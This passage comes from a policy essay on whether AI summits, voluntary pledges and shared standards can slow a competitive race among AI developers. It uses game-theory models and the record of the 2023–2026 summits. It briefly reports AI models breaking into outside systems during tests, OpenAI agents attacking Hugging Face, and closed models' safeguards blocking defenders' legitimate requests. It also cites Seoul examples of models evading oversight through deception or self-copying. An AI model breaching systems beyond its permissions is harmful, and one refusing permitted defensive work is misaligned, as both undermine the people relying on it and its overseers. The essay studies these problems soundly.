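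When the students had 25 tokens each and could not communicate, they earned about 21% of the maximum possible from the shared resource. They earned 55% with a single face-to-face discussion and 73% with a discussion before every round, although nobody outside the group enforced their agreements. When each student had only 10 tokens, and so less temptation to overuse the resource and less power to damage it, repeated discussion brought groups close to the maximum.

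The researchers also let some groups fine one another. Fines without discussion raised earnings to only 37%, and most of that disappeared once the researchers subtracted the fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines kept about 90%. Penalties worked best when the people subject to them had first talked and agreed to use them, so a simple contrast between words and penalties doesn't fit these results well.

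Two reviews show that this result extends beyond one laboratory. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) analysed more than 100 experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised the rate of cooperation by 40 percentage points or more. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication increased cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a normal distribution, the average participant who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages. Diplomats spend much of a summit negotiating a written declaration, but Balliet's comparison suggests that their conversations during the summit may matter more.

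There are good reasons not to expect effects this large among AI developers. The students were playing for modest sums, while a frontier developer may have billions of dollars at stake, and the results with 25 tokens show that talk had less effect when the temptation was greater. The students also spoke only for themselves, but a chief executive who feels bound by a promise still answers to a board, and a minister who makes one may lose the next election. Ostrom's groups saw the total investment after every round, so they soon knew if someone had cheated, whereas a company can train a model in secret for months.

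The small size of the groups is a less certain objection. Balliet found that communication had a larger effect in larger groups, though even a large laboratory group is tiny compared with a UN meeting. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a dinner for their chief executives might resemble the experiments more closely than a summit of 90 governments does.

### Standards that outsiders can use

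A meeting can also influence people who never attend it. Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even if they don't trust their competitors, because customers avoid dangerous goods, injured people sue and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also profit from getting to market quickly, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They argue that the same pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, many possible victims are not customers, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than the responsible company could pay for.

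A shared standard would help with the first of these problems. At the Security Council, Amodei said that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing the major risks of AI. A bank choosing between two models has little way to check that claim. If every developer ran the same test and published the result, the bank could compare the results, an investor could ask why one company had failed, and an engineer could use the results to decide where to work. In a negligence case, a court could consider the standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

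Common rules for reporting incidents might matter even more. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during tests. Without a shared definition of an incident, a company that reports four may look more dangerous than one that has had ten and reported none. A reporting standard that applied to both would reduce the disadvantage of being candid.

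Losing customers and staff could also be the penalty for racing that the original prisoner's dilemma lacks. But customers can punish a reckless company only if they have somewhere else to go. Suppose these losses lower a developer's payoff by 1.5 if it races alone but by only 0.5 if both race. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, but mutual racing is worth 0.5, more than the 0 from restraining alone. The developers are in an assurance game again, this time with a threshold of one half. Standards can reduce the need for trust, but developers may still have to trust each other if the whole industry could become less careful at once.

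Askell and colleagues cite two American schemes that set voluntary standards in other dangerous industries, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

### Voluntary rules as drafts for law

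Legislators who want to regulate AI have to define terms such as "frontier model", "dangerous capability" and "adequate test". AI companies understand these subjects better than most parliaments do. If companies and governments have already agreed on definitions at a meeting and used them for a year, a legislature can copy the parts that worked and add penalties for noncompliance.

A voluntary rule can also change who supports making it law. A company may at first oppose a mandatory test because of the expense. Once it has signed the rule and built the test, it has already paid much of that expense and a competitor that didn't sign has not, so it has a commercial reason to want the test required of everyone. If companies expect such a law within two years, that expectation can affect their decisions now, because a developer that ignores the test today may have to rebuild its products later.

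International agreement matters because AI companies can relocate fairly easily, as Askell and colleagues point out. A country that legislates alone may fear losing them. If several governments base their laws on the same draft, a company gains less by moving.

Company promises can also take the place of a law instead of leading to one. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government regulation, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. A minister who has just announced company promises may find it harder to argue that a law is urgent. Whether the promises serve as a draft for a law or a substitute for one will depend partly on whether the officials who negotiated them set a date to review them.

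Some scholars doubt that penalties matter as much as sceptics believe. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states tend to keep their treaties because they negotiated them to suit their interests, because following an established rule is easier than reconsidering every decision, and because officials feel obliged to obey the law. They attributed most violations to vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy, and few to deliberate cheating. They recommended reporting, technical help and ways of settling disputes, and considered sanctions costly and seldom effective.

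Downs, Rocke and Barsoom criticized this managerial school for drawing its evidence from treaties that were easy to keep. The disagreement is narrower when applied to AI. A government may fail to report an incident because nobody has told it what counts as one, or because it has no staff able to investigate. Clearer rules and training would help such a government, which would gain little by cheating. But the managerial approach has much less to offer when a company promises to delay a model worth billions of dollars, because the company would have a strong reason to break the promise even if it understood it perfectly.

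### Amodei's proposals to the Security Council

Dario Amodei gave the Security Council a version of the optimistic view in the form of practical steps. He spoke by video link on 23 September 2026, at what Stanciuc reported was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua listed three areas in which he wanted governments to cooperate:

1. Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
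2. Systems for evaluation and verification, so that states can assess what frontier models are able to do and check one another's commitments.
3. Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

The order matters to the argument. Few governments would gain from letting terrorists build biological weapons with AI, so a ban would require them to give up very little, which makes it shallow cooperation by the measure of Downs and colleagues. But a shallow agreement could still give officials practice in working together and show each government that the others will sign something. Verification would then replace some of that trust with evidence, and the standards would give customers and courts information they now lack.

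Askell and colleagues give a theoretical reason for going in stages. If two parties open themselves to scrutiny a little at a time, neither gains much by cheating at any one stage, and each stage gives them more reason to expect cooperation at the next. The risk is that governments complete the easy stages and stop. For example, they might ban AI-made biological weapons, which would not by itself delay any training run.

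The American response to the proposals was mixed. Two days before Amodei spoke, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described discussions with China about notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security, which is close to part of Amodei's third step. But President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The US government seemed willing to exchange warnings, which require little of it, but not to accept a structure that might slow its companies.

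Britain wants to go further. Borenstein and Peltz reported that its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, so Britain will need either to change the US government's view of the payoffs or to find standards that the US government thinks American companies can meet without losing their lead.

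## The view that meetings can make the race worse or protect the leading companies

Some critics think summits can do harm by making the race look more worth winning, protecting the leading companies, and giving governments an excuse not to legislate.

### Advertising the prize

People who warn that AI could overpower humanity are also claiming that AI will be extremely powerful, and some listeners will want to own it. Sam Altman suggested in a February 2023 Twitter post that this had already happened. He credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and he was not describing a summit, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI began.

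In the assurance game from the previous section, a developer gets 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing against a cautious rival. Suppose the speeches at a summit convince both developers that coming first is worth far more than they had thought, so the payoff from racing against a cautious rival rises to 4.

| | Developer 2 restrains | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
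| **Developer 1 races** | 4, −2 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Developer 1 now does better by racing, whether its rival restrains itself (4 rather than 3) or races (−1.5 rather than −2), and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers still believe in the disaster that frightened them, but they race anyway and each gets −1.5.

A smaller increase in the payoff from racing alone also makes restraint harder to justify. If that payoff is 2.5, restraint is the better choice only when a developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back, up from one third in the original assurance game. If the payoff is above 3, racing is better even when the developer is certain its rival will hold back.

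Not all talk about AI's benefits has this effect. In the RAND model, the gain from accelerating depends on the gap between the payoffs for coming first and second. The earlier example set these payoffs at 10 and 2, which made the gain 2. Raising the first-place payoff to 18 doubles the gain to 4, but also raising the second-place payoff to 10 brings it back to 2. A speech about medicines that everyone will share should therefore do less harm than one about the winner dominating everyone else.

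In September 2026, people often discussed AI's dangers alongside the wealth it could create. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and contained a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

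Neither event shows that a meeting raised anyone's estimate of the prize. Trump already believed in it, and investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, as Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* People with that much at stake probably learn little about the prize from a summit. The argument is more plausible for governments that had given AI little attention. If it is right, governments that attend should expand their AI programmes more than similar governments that stay away. Sceptics would expect no difference, and optimists would expect attendees to become more willing to slow down.

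### Learning how close the rivals are

Competitors can also learn about one another at meetings. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple model to show why this might be dangerous.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

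A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

The table below applies the report's formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster.

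| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With no information, each team has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions would improve that chance a little but also risk disaster in races the team would have won anyway, so in these examples both teams choose complete safety. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions, because it will probably lose otherwise.

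When both teams know everything, the danger comes from close races. The leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the other team would have reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it. With the same *e*, a leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety.

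If two hostile developers reveal their capabilities to each other at a summit, the risk in the top row rises from 33% to 42%. If the summit also halves their enmity, the risk instead falls to 23%. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower and capabilities vary less, disclosure alone reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favoured building trust and agreeing on common aims, though they acknowledged that secrecy could make this harder. But a speech claiming that the winner of the AI race will control the future could raise enmity again, since enmity in this model measures how much a team minds losing.

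In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, disclosure makes restraint easier, because a firm that sees its rival cheating can respond at once. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once and can't make agreements. Real developers revise their plans constantly, which is a reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a developer that learns of a rival's breakthrough days before release may only have time to hurry. If developers shortened their safety tests after learning at a meeting that a rival was close behind, that would support *Racing to the Precipice*. Sceptics would expect no change in testing, and optimists would expect both companies to slow down.

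### Pledges in place of laws

A voluntary pledge can weaken the incentive for restraint even if every developer keeps it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, racing always gives a developer a payoff 1 higher than restraint. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 40% chance of a law that would fine it 3 for racing. The expected fine is 1.2, so restraint is the better choice. The developers then sign a pledge to publish their safety policies, the government announces that it has dealt with the problem, and the chance of the law drops to 25%. The expected fine is now 0.75, so both developers race.

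One domestic example that seems to fit this view is the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Basu concluded that the accord made industry self-regulation the official American response to a run of safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws nine weeks later.

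But Sacks had rejected the idea of a federal AI regulator in August, before the accord existed. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was becoming "a panic". An administration with those views didn't need the accord as a reason not to legislate. The accord may have made inaction easier to defend, although its text mentions future "laws or regulations" and Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

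Other governments passed laws after companies had made promises. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that followed the Seoul commitments of 2024. He describes them as transparency laws, meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. That is close to what the companies had volunteered to do in Seoul. Similarly, within about three months of the first White House commitments in 2023, President Biden issued an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

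Companies' lobbying is also evidence against a strong version of the argument, in which pledges are enough to hold off laws. In an August 2026 post, Amodei recalled that six months earlier most of the industry was still pushing for federal preemption, which would have overridden all state regulation of AI. If pledges had been enough, the companies would have had less need to lobby.

Broken pledges can even strengthen the case for regulation. In an essay in Puel (2026), *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why France had called the Security Council meeting. He pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems in the summer of 2026, although both companies had promised to secure them better. He called the meeting the first stage of a slow but irreversible international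 effort at regulation. Barrot was defending his own initiative, and nothing guarantees a second stage, but he could judge the companies by what they had promised.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the argument that pledges substitute for regulation: they give politicians who already oppose regulation a way to justify their position. The evidence would be stronger if a government withdrew a bill and cited a pledge as the reason. If the argument is right, bills should stall more often where companies have just made promises. Sceptics would expect the promises to leave the legislative timetable unchanged, while optimists would expect laws based on them to arrive sooner.

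### Rules that favour the leaders

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* defines regulatory capture as a dominant company shaping regulation to protect established firms rather than the public or competition. Sacks accuses Amodei of attempting this. In August he said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage. When Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits in November, Sacks objected to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to VandeHei and Allen, and argued that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

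Fixed costs are a bigger burden for small companies. If a safety audit cost $10 million, Anthropic would hardly notice, but a start-up with annual sales of $20 million would spend half its revenue on it.

Some people who want regulation share part of this worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't run an AI company, asked the Security Council for a licensing system for frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing could keep out new companies whatever the proposer's motives.

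Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, speaking at the same meeting, was more concerned about who controls AI. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, his staff first tried to respond with closed frontier models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked their requests, so the staff switched to an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue also has a commercial interest. He did not oppose international rules in general, and he wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their agents did in an incident.

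Pakistan made a similar complaint on behalf of countries. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that if a few actors set the pace of frontier AI while restrictions held others back, a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Pakistan also warned against turning safety measures into "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as criticising American chip export controls or rules that would favour a few top models over open-source ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, so the warning also served Chinese diplomacy. But Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported that other developing countries also want more influence over the rules. Dar favoured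 limits on the speed of AI development, provided that a handful of companies and governments did not set them alone.

Exclusion could also add competitors to the race. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn reported that the British government then began studying how much it would suffer without American models, and that it has a £500 million fund for developing its own AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two fully informed teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when *e* is 1 and μ is 2. By the same reasoning, a licensing system that kept new companies out might make the race safer while protecting the leaders. Delangue would presumably answer that leaving AI to a few companies is itself a danger.

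### Whether the rules burden their authors

Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help their challengers. In his August post, he noted that the California law exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, so the start-up in the example above would pay nothing. He also wanted stricter tests for the most capable models than for less capable ones. He argued that limiting how fast the best models advance would hurt the frontier companies' business while others caught up.

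The industry's structure gives this reply some support. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A rule that covers only those systems won't affect most start-ups. Regulated industries can also stay competitive. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety and labour laws, though he concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier.

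Yet a rule that burdens the company that wrote it can still help that company if it burdens rivals more. If an audit costs Anthropic's nearest challenger three times as much as it costs Anthropic, Anthropic may gain an advantage. Exemptions protect the smallest companies but do less for a challenger just above the threshold, which has to pay for compliance while it is still trying to catch up.

The fixed-cost objection is strongest against audits and licences, but it is weak against limits on pace, because the leading company has the most to lose from waiting. Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks without a law requiring it to, though a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

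If the capture argument is right, the leading companies should push hardest for rules they already satisfy, and their market share should grow once those rules take effect. Sceptics would expect a summit not to change market shares, and optimists would expect the rules to reduce the leaders' advantage. Amodei's November plan includes some rules that would favour the leaders and some that would reduce their advantage. Rich companies could most easily afford its audits, but the plan would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

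## What the government summits have produced

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four global AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a joint text, but none of these texts imposes a legal duty on developers. Some of the bodies that formed around the summits still do useful work, although they too depend on companies' cooperation.

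| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Firmest promise on safety | Institutions and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No government that attended | Study the risks together and meet again in 2024 | A scientific report; British and American safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | A network of safety institutes |
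| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs, including China | US and UK | General support for safe and trustworthy AI | €109 billion in investment pledges |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, UK, China and Russia | No leading AI power | None beyond recognising voluntary measures | Voluntary initiatives in seven areas; at least $200 billion in investment pledges |

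### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain called the Bletchley summit to discuss the most capable general-purpose models. The governments there agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China both signed the declaration, which was a diplomatic success because they were competing over the technology.

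The countries at Bletchley declared that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They named nobody to check whether developers did so and set no consequence for refusing. They used the words "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve" instead of "shall", which treaties usually use to bind states. Each country could also classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, so a developer in a country without an AI law faced no new rule.

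In Seoul, leaders signed one declaration and ministers signed a longer statement the next day. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the organisers invited China only to the ministers' session. China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement, The Independent reported. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign it either, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time.

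The ministers' statement, published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), came closer to constraining developers than anything else the summits have produced. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk without added protections. Their examples included a model that gives meaningful help to people making chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The UK government made the plan the headline of its announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

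A shared threshold could change competitive incentives. If the American and British governments both barred the sale of any model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a developer whose model crossed that line would have to stop, but it would lose less ground because its rivals would have to stop at the same point. On shared thresholds, ministers in Seoul stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, and the statement that governments signed in Paris nine months later contains no thresholds. Companies separately promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, so each company could decide where to stop.

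### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. The Times had reported that Washington wanted the joint statement to leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The signatories instead stressed open AI models, a diverse AI industry and sustainable development, according to the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website.

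The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement for different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Many observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

If Britain's explanation was sincere, it declined to sign the statement because the text was too weak, which counts against the sceptics' claim that the least willing participant sets the terms. But according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, so other motives may have mattered more.

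A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed a text that was easy to accept. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments repeatedly "take note" of voluntary initiatives, which is how diplomats acknowledge something without endorsing it. The initiatives include a charter for widening access to AI, a collection of successful uses to copy and a playbook for training workers. The New Delhi text has a short passage on security but never uses the words "safety" or "risk", whereas "safety" appears about a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration.

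The number of signatories more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the demands on them shrank, as the consensus argument predicts. But the hosts' aims also changed. Britain wanted to discuss frontier risks, France wanted investment, and India, hosting the first of these summits in the Global South, wanted wider access to the technology. With only four summits, each with a different host, it is hard to tell how much the larger group contributed to the weaker demands.

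France announced more than €109 billion of investment in its AI sector over the next few years. Fortune put the boost from the New Delhi summit at $200 billion. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure, according to NewsX. If these figures are accurate, the later summits seem to have done more to speed AI up than to slow it down.

But the reason for doubting that safety pledges change a company's plans also applies to investment pledges. An investor that had already decided to build a data centre near Paris had a good reason to wait a few weeks and announce it beside the French president. In that case, the summit would have affected little beyond the timing of the announcement.

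### The International AI Safety Report

The best-documented product of the summits is a scientific report. The Bletchley summit led to a two-part "State of the Science" report by international experts, whose interim version came out as the Seoul summit opened. Ministers there noted its publication and looked forward to the final version before the next summit. The first full edition, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, appeared as the International AI Safety Report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

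The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced models can do, what harm they might cause and how well the available protections work, but it does not recommend policies. Companies don't have to provide data for it or delay a release because of its findings, so it can affect developers only through the governments, investors and employees who read it.

Governments can easily ignore the International AI Safety Report. The second edition came out about two weeks before 90 countries signed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". The report may still help in the way Peter Haas described, by giving officials in rival countries the same account of the danger. The United States and China both nominated advisers for the first edition. But both governments have kept racing since, and nobody has shown that the report changed what either one expects the other to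 do.

### The safety institutes and their network

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute a few days before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own at the summit, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) noted. The summit may have influenced when the two governments made these announcements more than whether they acted, since the British institute grew out of an existing government taskforce and President Biden had issued an executive order calling for AI safety testing days earlier.

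The case for a causal link is stronger for the international network of institutes. In Seoul, the leaders signed a separate statement of their "shared ambition to develop an international network". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported this as an agreement to launch one. Nine countries and the EU held the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. They had already tried out a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download that model, so the testers did not need Meta's permission.

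The institutes' names and missions soon changed. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included making voluntary testing agreements with companies and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

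The British institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI after it was renamed, so a new name doesn't prove that the work changed. The American change may be more substantial, because a body with a duty to protect companies from foreign rules is poorly suited to helping other countries write those rules.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the AI Security Institute as a leading centre of expertise but points out that it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The institute has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident, and it cannot make a company act when the two disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants the government to have legal powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment.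 Even these powers would have limited reach, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

Suppose the institute finds that a new model can help attackers shut down a power grid, and the developer's own testers disagree. The institute can show the company its results and warn ministers. The company will probably fix the problem if that takes three days, since a public dispute would hurt it more than the delay. But if the fix would take four months and let a rival overtake the company, the institute has no penalty large enough to outweigh that loss.

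Testing can still affect the competition by giving companies better information about their rivals' capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding new capabilities undermines restraint. An institute that tested every leading model early and reported dangerous jumps would make hiding them harder. This would work only if developers submitted all their strongest models and let their rivals learn something from the results, and voluntary access doesn't guarantee that they will do either.

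### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance came from a process separate from the summits. UN members agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The leaders in Seoul had welcomed the discussions on that compact in their declaration, but this is very weak evidence that their summit led to either body.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the opening that he hoped for concrete action, and the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Forty experts had completed the report in three months. The meeting closed with a call for an inclusive and collaborative governance system, according to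 Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

The General Assembly designed the Dialogue, which will meet again in New York in May 2027, as a platform for discussion (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). The Dialogue can't pass rules, and the panel can advise governments but can't prescribe policies or inspect companies. The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, which leaves out military advantage, one of the main things states are competing for.

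A stronger mandate might have changed little for many governments in Geneva. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, told the meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and set standards, according to 王 and 陈. A country without people who can test a model would struggle to enforce a rule about it. The Dialogue could help by spreading expertise, though this would do little to slow frontier companies in the next year or two.

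### China's organisation in Shanghai

Nine days after the Geneva meeting closed, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Roytburg noted that no major Western democracy joined.

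The organisation has a treaty, a headquarters and members, which makes it more substantial than a summit declaration. Its aim under the founding agreement is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. China's state news agency described those aims but mentioned no power to inspect models or punish developers. The organisation has no authority over the American companies. It could affect Chinese companies if the Chinese government applied its standards at home, but the government can already regulate those companies without a treaty.

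The four summits did not obviously lead to this organisation either. Guterres called it a "natural development" of a governance initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The organisation may help China compete as well as promote cooperation. China has promoted it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies in charge, and countries that accept the offer may end up using Chinese models.

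### A binding treaty for comparison

In May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, the Council of Europe adopted a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty that September, on the first day it was open for signature. China took no part in the negotiations, which began in 2022.

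A country that ratifies the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must require risk assessments, give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties would affect a developer only through the laws of a country that had ratified the convention. The convention sets up regular meetings of its members to review progress, but it does not create an international court that could fine a company.

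The convention has wide exemptions. A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each country can either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

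Those exemptions cover much of the AI race. Developers compete mainly by training stronger models that nobody outside the company can use yet, and states compete partly for military advantage. A developer could neglect safety for months during a training run, and its government might still comply with the convention.

The convention comes into force three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. None had ratified it by the middle of 2025, more than a year after its adoption. By Downs and colleagues' measure, it is also shallow for the EU, because the EU's AI Act already imposes more detailed duties on companies. The convention has a much stronger legal form than the Seoul ministers' statement, but the thresholds the ministers envisaged would have restrained frontier developers more if governments had agreed on them.

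### The plan for Manchester

Britain wants its presidency of the G20 to produce a global agreement on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out the plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" around four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
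2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20's leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham wants them to ratify the compact there, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). G20 leaders normally issue political statements with no legal force. States ratify treaties under their own constitutions, often with a vote in parliament, and Burnham's office has not described the compact as a treaty. The parliamentary committee behind *Guardrails for growth* has gone further by asking for evidence on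 how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

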